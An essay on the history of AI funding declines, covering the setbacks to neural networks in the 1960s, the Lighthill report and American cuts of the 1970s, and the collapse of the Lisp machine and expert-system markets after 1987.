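The United States had three main neural network projects in the early 1960s, and two had stopped by about 1966. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group had a good training rule for single-layer networks and spent years looking for one that worked on several layers. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded," he told Olazaran. Meanwhile, his single-layer rule was working very well in antennas that learned to filter out jamming, and he moved to that work. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used related methods to cancel echoes on telephone lines, and by the late 1980s even the cheapest modems contained what Widrow described as a neural network with one neuron.

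Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran into the same problem with a machine called Minos, whose funding ran out in 1966. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began building Shakey, a mobile robot that reasoned with symbols.

Only Rosenblatt's group was left when the book came out, and he was already short of money. Marvin Denicoff, who handled AI projects at ONR, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger funds well before 1969. Denicoff said ONR's grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA (later DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. But Richard O'Brien, a Cornell colleague, said after Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until new limits on military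 research took effect. Both accounts could be roughly right, because Rosenblatt also had grants for other work, including experiments on memory in rats. With such different figures, nobody can give a reliable percentage for the fall in his funding.

Minsky and Papert's influence began before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969, however. Minsky had been making many of the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, he and Papert started the project in about 1963, and he had consulted for SRI. Minsky also recalled neural network researchers seeking funds for bigger machines that did not seem to be going anywhere, and Papert admitted that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing money wasted on such attempts.

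The symbolic AI groups at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford won out. ARPA supplied about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964 and concentrated it on a few centres. The money also gave these groups computers, whereas Rosen's group had no machine for simulations until 1964. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the pessimistic reading of the proofs prevailed because symbolic AI had become established, with its own system of funding and authority. This is a persuasive account of why people came to treat a guess as a theorem, but it explains less about Widrow, who belonged to neither camp by then and whose networks really had stopped improving.

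### Was symbolic AI a superior alternative?

In 1963, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman made the case for replacing neural networks with symbolic AI. They edited the main collection of early AI papers and left neural networks out, writing that symbolic programs had made "tangible progress" while progress with neural networks was "barely discernible". Minsky argued in 1968 that symbolic programs could solve much harder problems because their programmers gave them suitable methods and facts to begin with, whereas a neural network had to start from almost nothing.

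Symbolic AI was clearly ahead in the difficulty of the problems it solved. Programs by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw proved theorems in logic and played chess, and no perceptron did anything comparable. But Rosenblatt was trying to build a machine that learned to recognise things, and Minsky said in the same passage that his side had agreed to set learning aside until they understood how to represent knowledge. By 1973 the organisers of an international AI conference were refusing papers on pattern recognition. Symbolic AI can hardly have been a better way to build machines that learn, since its leaders had postponed that work.

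The two techniques did compete in vision. In 1963 Larry Roberts, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, wrote a program that turned a digitised picture of blocks into a line drawing and compared the lines with stored descriptions of solid shapes. It worked only on very simple scenes, but it could use geometry, which the perceptron could not. Richard Duda, who worked on pattern recognition at SRI, told Olazaran that this research had impressed him and his colleagues. Their opinion counts for more than Minsky's or Feigenbaum's because they had spent years working on the technique that lost. Even so, nobody seems to have tested the two approaches on the same pictures, as ARPA later did with translation systems.

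SRI is therefore a fair example of displacement, at least for robot vision. Widrow is not, because he kept his technique and found a better use for it. Rosenblatt is a harder case. ARPA funded his rivals, but it had never funded him, so symbolic AI did more to keep his work from growing than to take away anything he had. A loose definition of displacement could include this, but it would also include almost anyone who loses a grant competition.

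The overshoot definition also fits Rosenblatt's case poorly. He promised too much in the newspapers, and the publicity annoyed other scientists, but Denicoff said he failed to get ARPA's money because he "wasn't offering a large pay-off" in practical applications. His rivals made bold claims too. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, but the article was about Shakey, and Rosen thought the attention had done his group some good. Since both sides made extravagant claims in the 1960s, the claims alone cannot explain why only one of them lost support.

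### The return in the 1980s

A small amount of research on neural networks continued through the 1970s, often labeled as neuroscience or psychology, and Europe accounted for a larger share of it than before. In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson brought some of these researchers together at a small meeting in California. Two developments then gave people outside the group a reason to reconsider neural networks.

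The first came from the physicist John Hopfield in 1982. In his network every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions, and each unit's state s is +1 or −1. Storing a set of patterns means giving a positive weight to pairs of units that usually agree across the patterns and a negative weight to pairs that usually differ. Hopfield defined an energy for the whole network:

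E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Units switch one at a time to match the weighted sum of their inputs. Each switch lowers E or leaves it unchanged, so the network must eventually settle. If it starts from a damaged version of a stored pattern, it usually settles on the complete one. The network can store only about 15 patterns for every 100 units, and the method does not train hidden layers. But it let physicists analyse networks with loops, which Minsky and Papert's main theorems did not cover.

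Backpropagation, the second development, is a way of training the hidden layers. It replaces each unit's sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. With a threshold, a small change usually has no effect, so it gives no indication of how to adjust the weight. The program runs an example through the network, measures the error, L, at the output, and then works backwards. To find the error signal for a hidden unit, it adds up the signals of the units that the hidden unit feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiplies the total by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve. From these signals it calculates ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and changes every weight by a small step, −η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this over many examples gradually reduces the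 error, although, as Minsky objected, the process can get stuck at a point where every small change increases it. Paul Werbos described the method in his 1974 thesis, but few people noticed. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

Symbolic programs were still poor at speech and pattern recognition, and computing had become much cheaper, which also helped revive neural networks. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made an argument from biology that many people found convincing. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person recognises a face in a few hundred, so the brain must do it in fewer than about a hundred steps. AI programs of the time needed millions, which suggested that the brain does a great deal in parallel.

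Within two years, companies were putting millions of dollars into neural networks and Caltech was turning away interested graduate students, Pennisi reported in 1988 in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. By 1996, a textbook listed neural networks as one of the three main approaches to AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* in Communications of the ACM, though a second decline had begun by then.

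### Was the neglect a mistake?

The case for underinvestment rests on how little the missing idea required. Rosenblatt had listed the training of earlier layers among his open problems in 1962. The solution needed only calculus that engineers already knew, and a computer of the 1960s could have tested it on a network as small as the one for XOR. The field lacked people working on the problem, and with more of them it might also have noticed Werbos's work. Minsky said in 1981 that ten years had passed without another significant paper on perceptrons, and he joked that he and Papert had been too greedy and left nothing for students to do.

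However, three capable groups had already spent years trying to train networks with several layers. Nils Nilsson, one of the SRI researchers, says in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that the field declined mainly because no one could work out how to do it. Computers were another obstacle. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR and defended him against his critics, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. A computer engineer commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a later essay on the episode, agrees that special hardware was possible but would have been very expensive, because a network needs many circuits working at once, while an ordinary processor reuses a few. Denicoff doubted that money was usually what researchers lacked, because he had heard too many of them ask for one more year and one more million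 dollars.

The funding agencies were probably right not to build Rosenblatt a giant machine, since nobody knew how to train it. But paying a handful of mathematicians and students to keep working on layered networks would have cost very little, and the failure to do so is hard to defend, even allowing that nobody knew a training method was so close. Such funding might have brought backpropagation forward by some years, though not the computers and data that the later successes also needed.

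### A technique declined while its field grew

| Question | Neural networks, about 1965 to the mid-1980s |
|---|---|
| Did promises exceed results? | Yes, by a wide margin, but the same was true of symbolic AI |
| What money fell? | SRI's funding for Minos ended in 1966, and Rosenblatt's grants had dwindled by 1971; no reliable total exists |
| Was there a superior alternative, and did money and people move to it? | For robot vision at SRI, yes; for learning and pattern recognition in general, no |
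| Did the abandoned technique return? | Yes, in the 1980s, after about fifteen to twenty years |

This was not a winter for AI as a whole. ARPA funded symbolic AI generously in the years when Widrow and Rosen gave up on neural networks, and the field's worst funding troubles came later. How the researchers fared depended largely on whether they were willing to change techniques. Rosen, Nilsson and Duda switched to symbolic AI in about 1966, and SRI became one of the leading AI centres in the country. Rosenblatt kept working at Cornell on a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak, but by his last months he had very little money left to run it.

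## The British and American funding cuts of the 1970s

Symbolic AI received most of the funding in the 1960s, but its funders began to doubt it in the 1970s. Britain and the United States cut AI funding for largely different reasons, and one of the American reasons was a law about military spending that was unrelated to AI's results. Popular histories call this period the first AI winter, which the online article *AI Winter* dates from 1974 to 1980. These histories tend to start with a hostile report that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for a British research council in 1972, and to treat the American cuts as part of the same loss of confidence.

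### Why Britain asked for a report

The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main funder of scientific research in British universities. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill, an outsider to AI, was a Cambridge professor famous for his work on fluids and jet engine noise. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that Lighthill spent 39 days on the review and charged £12.60 a day.

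The SRC was worried about Edinburgh, which had the most important AI group in the country. Donald Michie had founded the group in 1963 and wanted to build intelligent robots. Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who joined him from Cambridge, were more interested in using computers to understand the mind. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that the disagreements grew steadily worse until Gregory left in 1970, and says the SRC called in Lighthill because it had heard about the quarrels. Edinburgh also wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10.

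Agar found that the SRC gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer" before he began. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writing that the SRC specifically wanted to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If Haigh is right, the British cut fits the overshoot definition less well than it seems to, because the SRC already wanted to get rid of a quarrelsome laboratory. Disappointing results gave it a reason, but it would probably have looked for another if the results had been better.

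### Lighthill's three categories

The SRC published the report with four replies as a "paper symposium", Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill divided AI into three categories and gave each a letter:

- **A, advanced automation.** Machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical.
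- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system.** Models of the brain and of human psychology, which researchers can compare with experiments.
- **B, the bridge between them, or "building robots".** Machines and programs that imitate human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or using language, without doing a useful job. Lighthill counted chess programs here.

Lighthill thought that automation and brain research had made respectable progress, though much less than researchers had hoped. In his view, the bridge between the two had failed, and without it AI was not really a single field. He expected it to split within 25 years, with automation moving closer to engineering and the brain models becoming part of psychology and neurobiology.

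Agar points out that Michie had drawn almost the same map in his 1965 report to the SRC, which showed the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark.

Lighthill also compared promises with results, as the overshoot definition would suggest. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He checked how earlier predictions had turned out. After 25 years of work, chess programs played at the level of a decent county club player. He called machine translation the field's most notorious disappointment, citing the American review of 1966.

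### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was that general-purpose programs have too many possibilities to search. Suppose that a program plans a series of actions and has n options at each step. After r steps, the number of possible paths is

N = nʳ

With ten options, each extra step makes the search ten times longer. The table shows what this means for a computer that checks a million paths a second, and how much it helps to have a rule that discards seven of the ten options at every step:

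| Steps | Paths with 10 options | Time | Paths with 3 options | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | 729 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 1 trillion | Nearly 12 days | 531,441 | Half a second |
| 18 | 1 million trillion | About 32,000 years | 387 million | 6.5 minutes |

If a program must check ten options at every step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. A good rule for discarding options, called a heuristic, helps much more. But Lighthill argued that heuristics work because people put their own knowledge of a problem into them, so they work only on that problem. His best example was Dendral, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and owed its success to the extensive knowledge of chemistry built into it.

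Lighthill applied the same argument to Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on a simulated table. He admired the program but pointed out that a large computer could only just keep up a slow conversation about a very small world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat the same methods in a bigger world.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about this problem for years and that finding good heuristics was a large part of their work. He thought it didn't matter whether people supplied the heuristics. He said nobody could know yet whether heuristics could ever cope with a large body of knowledge, and he called Lighthill's pessimism "almost an act of faith".

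Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, gave one example of a general principle, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about finding the shortest route through a network. Their program adds the distance already covered on each path to an estimate of the distance left, and always extends the path with the lowest total. It always finds the shortest route if the estimate is never too high. The theorem applies to any network, but someone has to supply the estimate. Needham doubted there were many more such principles to find.

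Lighthill was right that the general methods of 1972 could not handle large problems. But he had not shown that better methods were impossible, which would have been a stronger reason to stop funding the search for them.

### What the other researchers said

Sutherland mainly objected to the idea of a bridge. He said the B should stand for basic research, which studies how intelligent behaviour is possible, whether or not it helps engineers or biologists. Robots were useful for this because they had to deal with the real world. For instance, researchers had not realised how messy pictures of real scenes were until they gave them to computers.

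Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that aerodynamics links aircraft engineering to the study of birds, and that wind tunnels help to test aerodynamics but are not themselves the link. He also complained that Lighthill had not asked to see the robots when he visited Edinburgh and had not consulted the leading Americans, although several of them appear in Lighthill's list of sources.

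John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, made a similar case in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that Lighthill had missed the field's main subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, which is much the same for a person, an animal or a machine. For example, a chess player has to look ahead whether it is a person or a computer. Michie, Gregory and McCarthy also debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London in 1973, and the BBC filmed the debate.

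But AI's defenders admitted many of the field's weaknesses. Sutherland wrote that Britain had little first-class basic research in AI and that much of it was about seven years behind the best American work, so it would be a mistake to spend a large sum such as £1 million immediately. Michie disagreed. McCarthy complained that researchers described programs that did something new without explaining how the programs worked. He also wrote that people who invented general problem-solving schemes had made wrong predictions, and asked them to be more guarded in future. He himself lost a £250 bet that chess programs would improve greatly by 1978.

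### What Britain cut and what survived

Lighthill's report did not recommend any particular cuts, and he removed his comments on British projects from the published version. But according to Howe, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted about ten years.

In 1974, after an internal review, the University of Edinburgh replaced its School of Artificial Intelligence with a single department and moved Michie into a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) describes the following years as lean and reports that the new department had only four academic staff by 1979.

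That number is less dramatic than it sounds, because the department was small from the start. According to Archives of IT, it began with four senior people and their research fellows and students. Two of its members, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to computer science in 1979, so some of its work continued there. The SRC's yearly spending on AI would be a better measure, but nobody seems to have published those figures.

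A good deal of research survived. Work on Freddy II, a robot that used a camera to assemble wooden toys from a heap of parts, continued until 1976. David Warren and his colleagues wrote a fast version of Prolog, a programming language the Japanese later used in their Fifth Generation project. It ran on the DECsystem-10, which was the computer Edinburgh had been asking for, under a newer name. The department also began teaching undergraduates, and Geoffrey Hinton finished his PhD at Edinburgh in 1977 under Longuet-Higgins.

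In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because it had let the university sideline Michie. The end of the feuding probably did help. But Needham and another Cambridge academic had just reviewed British AI for the council and recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the work there had not flourished much. Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, Britain's response to the Japanese project, and Howe's department soon grew from 4 academic staff to 15.

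### Three causes of the American cuts

ARPA, which paid for most American AI research, had been unusually generous. According to Communications of the ACM, it funded well-connected groups without a formal competition and did not require them to deliver anything specific. This approach became harder to defend in the 1970s.

In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but the pressure to show military relevance continued, and in 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. The original amendment came before the 1973 Lighthill report, although Haigh dates the law to the same year as the report.

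Supporters of the law worried about the military's influence over universities during the Vietnam War. The law applied to every field that the Defense Department funded, so it was a change of policy, which neither definition of a winter covers. Disappointing results may have made AI more vulnerable, since a laboratory with a useful product could more easily show that its work was relevant. But a program that stacked toy blocks would have had the same difficulty however well it worked.

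In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme, at about $3 million a year, to build systems that could understand connected speech. The target was a vocabulary of 1,000 words with errors in fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Systems were allowed to restrict what people talked about and how they phrased it.

Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976. It stored all the sentences it could accept as one large network of sounds and, while processing speech, kept only the paths that matched best so far, which limited the combinatorial explosion. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted about 95 percent of its test sentences correctly. A rival system from the company BBN, which allowed people much more freedom in what they said, interpreted only 44 percent correctly.

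Lighthill had written in 1972 that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech were "wholly wasted". Harpy did far better than he expected, but by restricting the problem, as he had advised. DARPA still did not pay for a second programme. According to popular accounts, the agency had wanted something a pilot could talk to and felt misled when it got a program with a fixed grammar. The researchers had met the programme's goals, so the overshoot definition covers this case only if "promises" include what the funder hoped for.

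Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, described a third cause to Daniel Crevier for Crevier's history of AI. He said researchers had promised DARPA too much in their first proposals and delivered much less. They felt they could not promise less the next time, so they promised more. According to Moravec, people at DARPA eventually lost patience and talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts from $2 million a year to almost nothing.

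This is a textbook case of overshoot. It also explains why researchers go on exaggerating after they have been wrong, which the definition usually leaves out. Anyone who makes a modest proposal risks losing the grant to someone who promises more. McCarthy's complaint about failed predictions, made at the time, supports Moravec. But Moravec was recalling, many years later, what officials had said, and his account conflicts with Ron Ohlander's second-hand report to the Austin panel that speech was the main thing DARPA dropped. Without yearly totals for DARPA's spending on AI, it is hard to say which account is more accurate, or how much of any fall in spending was due to the law.

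### Haigh's argument that there was no winter

Haigh thinks that historians have paid too much attention to a few famous laboratories. He looked for figures that covered more of the field and found that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), was rising quickly:

| | 1969 | 1973 | Mid-1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of SIGART | About 620 | 1,241 | About 3,500 |

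Membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on artificial intelligence, grew by about 19 percent a year before the Lighthill report and 23 percent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became more common in books throughout the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded their own association in 1979.

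The opposite view comes mostly from people who were there. Alan Bundy, who arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, says in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Lighthill's report led to drastic funding cuts around the world. He is a good witness to what happened at Edinburgh, but he was less well placed to see whether Lighthill had any effect on Congress or DARPA.

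Haigh's figures show that interest in AI did not fall, but they do not measure research grants. Anyone curious about AI could join SIGART, including programmers in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them, while ARPA's largest contracts went to a handful of laboratories. If total funding had stayed the same from 1973 to 1978, funding per member would have fallen to about a third of its earlier level. His data on books also suggest that interest and money can move separately, because mentions of AI stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, when the big laboratories were very well funded.

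Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered. TWiT, summarising an interview with him, describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. This seems about right for the United States. If a winter requires a fall in both funding and interest across the whole field, there was no American winter in the 1970s. Britain is harder to judge, since the ACM is an American society and its membership is weak evidence about Edinburgh. The loss of confidence there was real and lasted a decade, though nobody can measure it.

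### Did the funders have something better?

Lighthill did name a rival to AI when he said that advanced automation had to compete with conventional engineering. His example was an automatic landing system for aircraft that used no AI and had satisfied the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy answered that the system depended on radio signals and a straight, clear runway, and that a plane landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would need AI. So conventional engineering was better at a different and easier job. Lighthill also wanted the SRC to keep funding automation, and the research he wanted to cut had no such competitor.

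Speech recognition is harder to classify. In the 1970s, IBM's speech group was already working on statistical methods for the same task as DARPA's systems. But these methods had not yet proved better, and DARPA stopped funding speech research instead of moving the money to them.

| Question | Britain, from 1973 | United States, about 1970 to 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Did promises exceed results? | Yes | Yes, though the speech programme met its written target |
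| What money fell? | Support for basic research, mainly at Edinburgh; no reliable total | Some large military contracts, and speech research after 1976; no reliable total |
| Was there a superior alternative, and did money and people move to it? | No | No |
| Did the abandoned technique return? | Basic AI research did, from 1983 | Speech research did in the mid-1980s, increasingly with statistical methods |

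But a better technique was emerging inside symbolic AI. Dendral had shown that a program with a lot of expert knowledge about one subject could succeed where general-purpose methods failed, and both Lighthill and his critics had noticed. The new technique did not cause the cuts, because the same laboratories worked on both kinds of program and DARPA could have kept funding them. It did give the laboratories something to sell when companies became interested in AI at the end of the decade. In 1986, with the commercial boom well under way, Lighthill told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

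## Lisp machines and expert systems: the commercial collapse after 1987

Two AI markets collapsed after 1987, though popular histories usually treat them as one market. The first was for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. The second was for expert systems and the tools for building them. Many customers bought both because the early tools ran on Lisp machines. Customers left Lisp machines for a better product, but most of those who gave up on expert systems seem not to have replaced them with anything comparable. The Defense Department also cut its AI research in those years, after a new official decided that the field had run out of ideas.

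### What a Lisp machine did

Researchers at MIT built the first Lisp machines in the 1970s because Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers. In most languages of the time, the programmer declared in advance that x and y would hold whole numbers, so the computer could add them without checking their types. In Lisp, x can hold a whole number and later a list of words, so the computer has to check which it holds while the program is running. To add x and y, an ordinary processor needs separate instructions to check the type of each, add them, and check that the result is not too big to store.

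The Symbolics 3600, the best-known Lisp machine, stored data in units of 36 bits instead of the usual 32. Some of the extra bits formed a tag that recorded the type of the data. The processor could add two values and check their tags at the same time, discarding the sum if the tags were wrong. Other circuits helped find memory that a program no longer needed. The machines also came with excellent programming tools that let a programmer stop a running program, inspect it, change it and carry on.

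Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both came out of MIT, sold Lisp machines, and Texas Instruments and Xerox sold their own versions. In the early 1980s, a company that wanted to develop a large expert system had few good alternatives to them.

### How ordinary workstations caught up

Special circuits give a processor a head start, but it lasts only if the processor improves as fast as its rivals. Suppose that a Lisp machine runs Lisp k times as fast as a general workstation, that the workstation's speed grows by a fraction g each year, and that the Lisp machine's speed grows by a smaller fraction s. The lead disappears after

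t = ln k / ln((1 + g) / (1 + s))

years. For example, a fourfold lead lasts about six years if workstations improve by 50 percent a year and Lisp machines by 20 percent. If the workstation also costs a third as much, the Lisp machine gives more speed for the money for only about another fifteen months. These rates are illustrative, but the real ones probably differed in the same direction. According to Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, companies such as Sun and Apollo had far more customers, and the makers of specialised machines could not keep up with them.

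Sun's yearly sales rose from about $210 million in 1986 to $540 million in 1987 and just over $1 billion in 1988. Symbolics' sales peaked at about $114 million in 1986 and then declined. Most of Sun's customers were engineers with no interest in Lisp, but their money paid for the faster processors. Sun rated its 1985 workstations at about 2 million instructions a second and its top 1987 model, which started at around $40,000, at 10 million. A Symbolics 3600 had cost around $100,000, and the company kept selling variations of the same design until it introduced a single-chip processor in 1988. Instructions per second are a poor guide to how fast a computer runs Lisp, since a Lisp machine does more with each instruction, but by 1987 some general workstations ran Lisp programs as fast as Lisp machines did.

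The Lisp machine industry seems to have been smaller, and to have collapsed more slowly, than popular histories say. They describe an industry worth half a billion dollars that disappeared in a single year. The market leader never sold much more than $110 million worth of machines in a year, and although Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, Symbolics lasted until 1993.

Most of the software survived the change of hardware. Lucid and Franz sold versions of Lisp for ordinary workstations, and IntelliCorp, which made one of the leading tools for building expert systems, converted it to run on personal computers. NASA wrote a rule-based tool called CLIPS in C, partly because Lisp tools and the machines to run them were expensive. Many programs therefore moved from Lisp machines to Lisp on ordinary computers, and then to other languages.

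Brad Allen of Inference, a company that sold expert-system tools, recalled that switching from one kind of hardware to another was very expensive for a software company in the 1980s. Lucid itself failed in the 1990s. Customers switched despite these problems, and most AI researchers benefited because they could run the same programs on cheaper computers.

This is the clearest case of displacement so far. Sun's machines did the same job, and buyers, who could compare price and speed at the time, switched to them. The timing fits too, since sales of Lisp machines fell while interest in expert systems was still near its peak. But customers were replacing a product rather than an AI technique. The change would certainly have felt like a winter to someone who lost a job at Symbolics, but not to a graduate student who finally got her own computer.

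### One rule at work

John McDermott's R1, later better known as XCON, checked orders for computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers could choose among many processors, disk drives, cables and cabinets, and could easily order parts that did not work together. McDermott designed the program to find missing parts and work out where everything should go.

The following three rules are much simpler than DEC's, but they work in the same way:

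- **Rule A:** If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller to the order and assign it to the drive.
- **Rule B:** If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
- **Rule C:** If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, add an empty cabinet to the order.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, which is already full. The program that applies the rules, called the inference engine, compares every rule with the facts. Only Rule A fits, so the engine adds a controller. It then compares them again. The controller has no slot and the cabinet is full, so Rule C fits and the engine adds a cabinet. On the next pass, Rule B fits and the engine puts the controller in the new cabinet. No rule fits after that, so the engine stops.

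The facts of this purchase led the engine to apply the rules in the order A, C, B, and a different purchase would have produced a different order. Working from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining. Other expert systems, such as the medical program Mycin, used backward chaining. They started with a possible conclusion, searched for rules that could establish it, and prompted the user for the facts those rules needed.

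Suppose DEC introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule A still applies because the order lists no separate controller, so the engine adds one that the customer does not need. Rule C may then add a cabinet to hold it. The resulting order looks correct, and the program gives no warning because its rules do not include what a controller is for. A person who knew that would notice the mistake. Researchers called this kind of failure brittleness.

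An engineer can fix Rule A by adding "and the drive has no built-in controller". But another rule may calculate the power supply by counting the controllers on the order, and its figure will then be too low. The rules never refer to each other by name, so the engineer has to find such connections by searching or testing. With n rules, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. XCON's original 480 rules make about 115,000 pairs. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that the system had grown to 6,200 rules, which make about 19 million. Most pairs don't interact, but the engineers had to know which ones did. They were also changing about half the rules every year.

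The AI researcher Doug Lenat tried to remove brittleness by giving a program common sense. He began the project, called Cyc, in the mid-1980s at a research consortium of American companies. According to Communications of the ACM, he estimated that it would take 2,000 person-years to write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has about 30 million rules, but it cannot yet learn the rest that way.

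### What XCON saved and what it cost

DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Many popular accounts give the same sum as the total for six years, which would be less than $7 million a year. The difference matters because XCON was expensive to maintain. By 1989, according to Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, including overheads, maintenance cost about $6 million a year. The systems saved several times that amount by DEC's figure, but barely more than that amount by the popular one.

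DEC's yearly figure is more plausible, because the company kept expanding the systems, which it would have had little reason to do for such a small return. But the figure also served as advertising, since DEC sold computers to companies that wanted to build their own expert systems.

Few customers were in DEC's position. It handled so many complicated orders that even a small improvement was worth a lot, and it could afford a large team. A company with a smaller problem might need nearly as many specialists but save much less.

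### Why the expert-system companies declined

In the mid-1980s, according to Senator, companies were investing around $1 billion a year in expert systems. Much of this money went to their own AI departments rather than to software vendors. But when some of the vendors' founders met in 2018 to discuss the industry, the historian Thomas Haigh was surprised to learn that many of their companies had had real customers and annual revenue of $10 million to $30 million. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) contains a transcript of the discussion.

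The founders disagreed about what had gone wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, who had led the work on the best-known early expert systems, repeated a message that the head of Fujitsu Laboratories gave him in 1987 for his American colleagues: "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Collecting the rules was most of the work, and the tools helped little with it. Feigenbaum said the companies had been selling reasoning when customers wanted answers.

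Lenat blamed the difficulty of the tools. He had advised Inference and admired its product, ART, but said that customers usually began by turning off the advanced features because they did not understand them. The remaining features did not justify the price. Haigh suggested that the companies had written software "designed by geniuses to be used by geniuses", and that its value therefore depended on people who were hard to find.

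Allen thought government money had given the companies a false idea of demand. When Inference released its product, sales reached $1 million a month almost immediately, but the buyers were organisations that wanted to try the technology. After trying it, they decided it was too expensive or that they could build what they needed themselves. This is close to the overshoot definition, except that early sales misled the sellers as well as the buyers.

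Others blamed management. Feigenbaum said the companies could attract only second- or third-rate business people, and IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. Peter Friedland, who had also worked there, pointed out that most young companies fail in any industry, and that only one of the four leading early biotechnology companies survived.

Haigh's comparison with relational databases, in Communications of the ACM, is a good test of these explanations. Like expert systems, relational databases began as a controversial idea in research laboratories, and start-ups with university connections brought them to market at about the same time. Some of those companies failed too, but the industry became enormous. Bad managers and impatient investors can explain why IntelliCorp did not become Oracle, but they don't explain why no other expert-system company did. Haigh's explanation is that most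 customers could not build the skills to use the software. As Allen pointed out, a growing market would also have made it easier to hire better managers.

Paul Harmon, who had covered the industry in a newsletter, doubted that most companies had ever needed several expert systems. He said that after thirty years the demand had still not appeared. Lenat and Friedland strongly disagreed, but neither could point to a large market that someone else had found later.

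### What replaced expert systems?

Some customers no doubt switched from expensive tools to something cheaper, but others must have stopped buying. The obvious candidates for a superior alternative are cheap rule engines on desktop computers, which did the same job. *AI By Any Other Name*, a 2005 article in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, says that government, industry and universities all adopted one of these engines, CLIPS. But if cheap engines had taken the market, the companies that sold them should have grown as the others declined. Harmon recalled that sellers of tools for personal computers, mid-sized machines and mainframes all faded at about the same time.

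There is a stronger case that ordinary software replaced expert systems. Senator reports that Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products. This suited large companies, which had to keep shared records in one database and found it hard to connect a separate expert system to it. An airline reservation, for example, passes through many people's hands over several days. Once the database included the useful part of the technique, a separate product was unnecessary.

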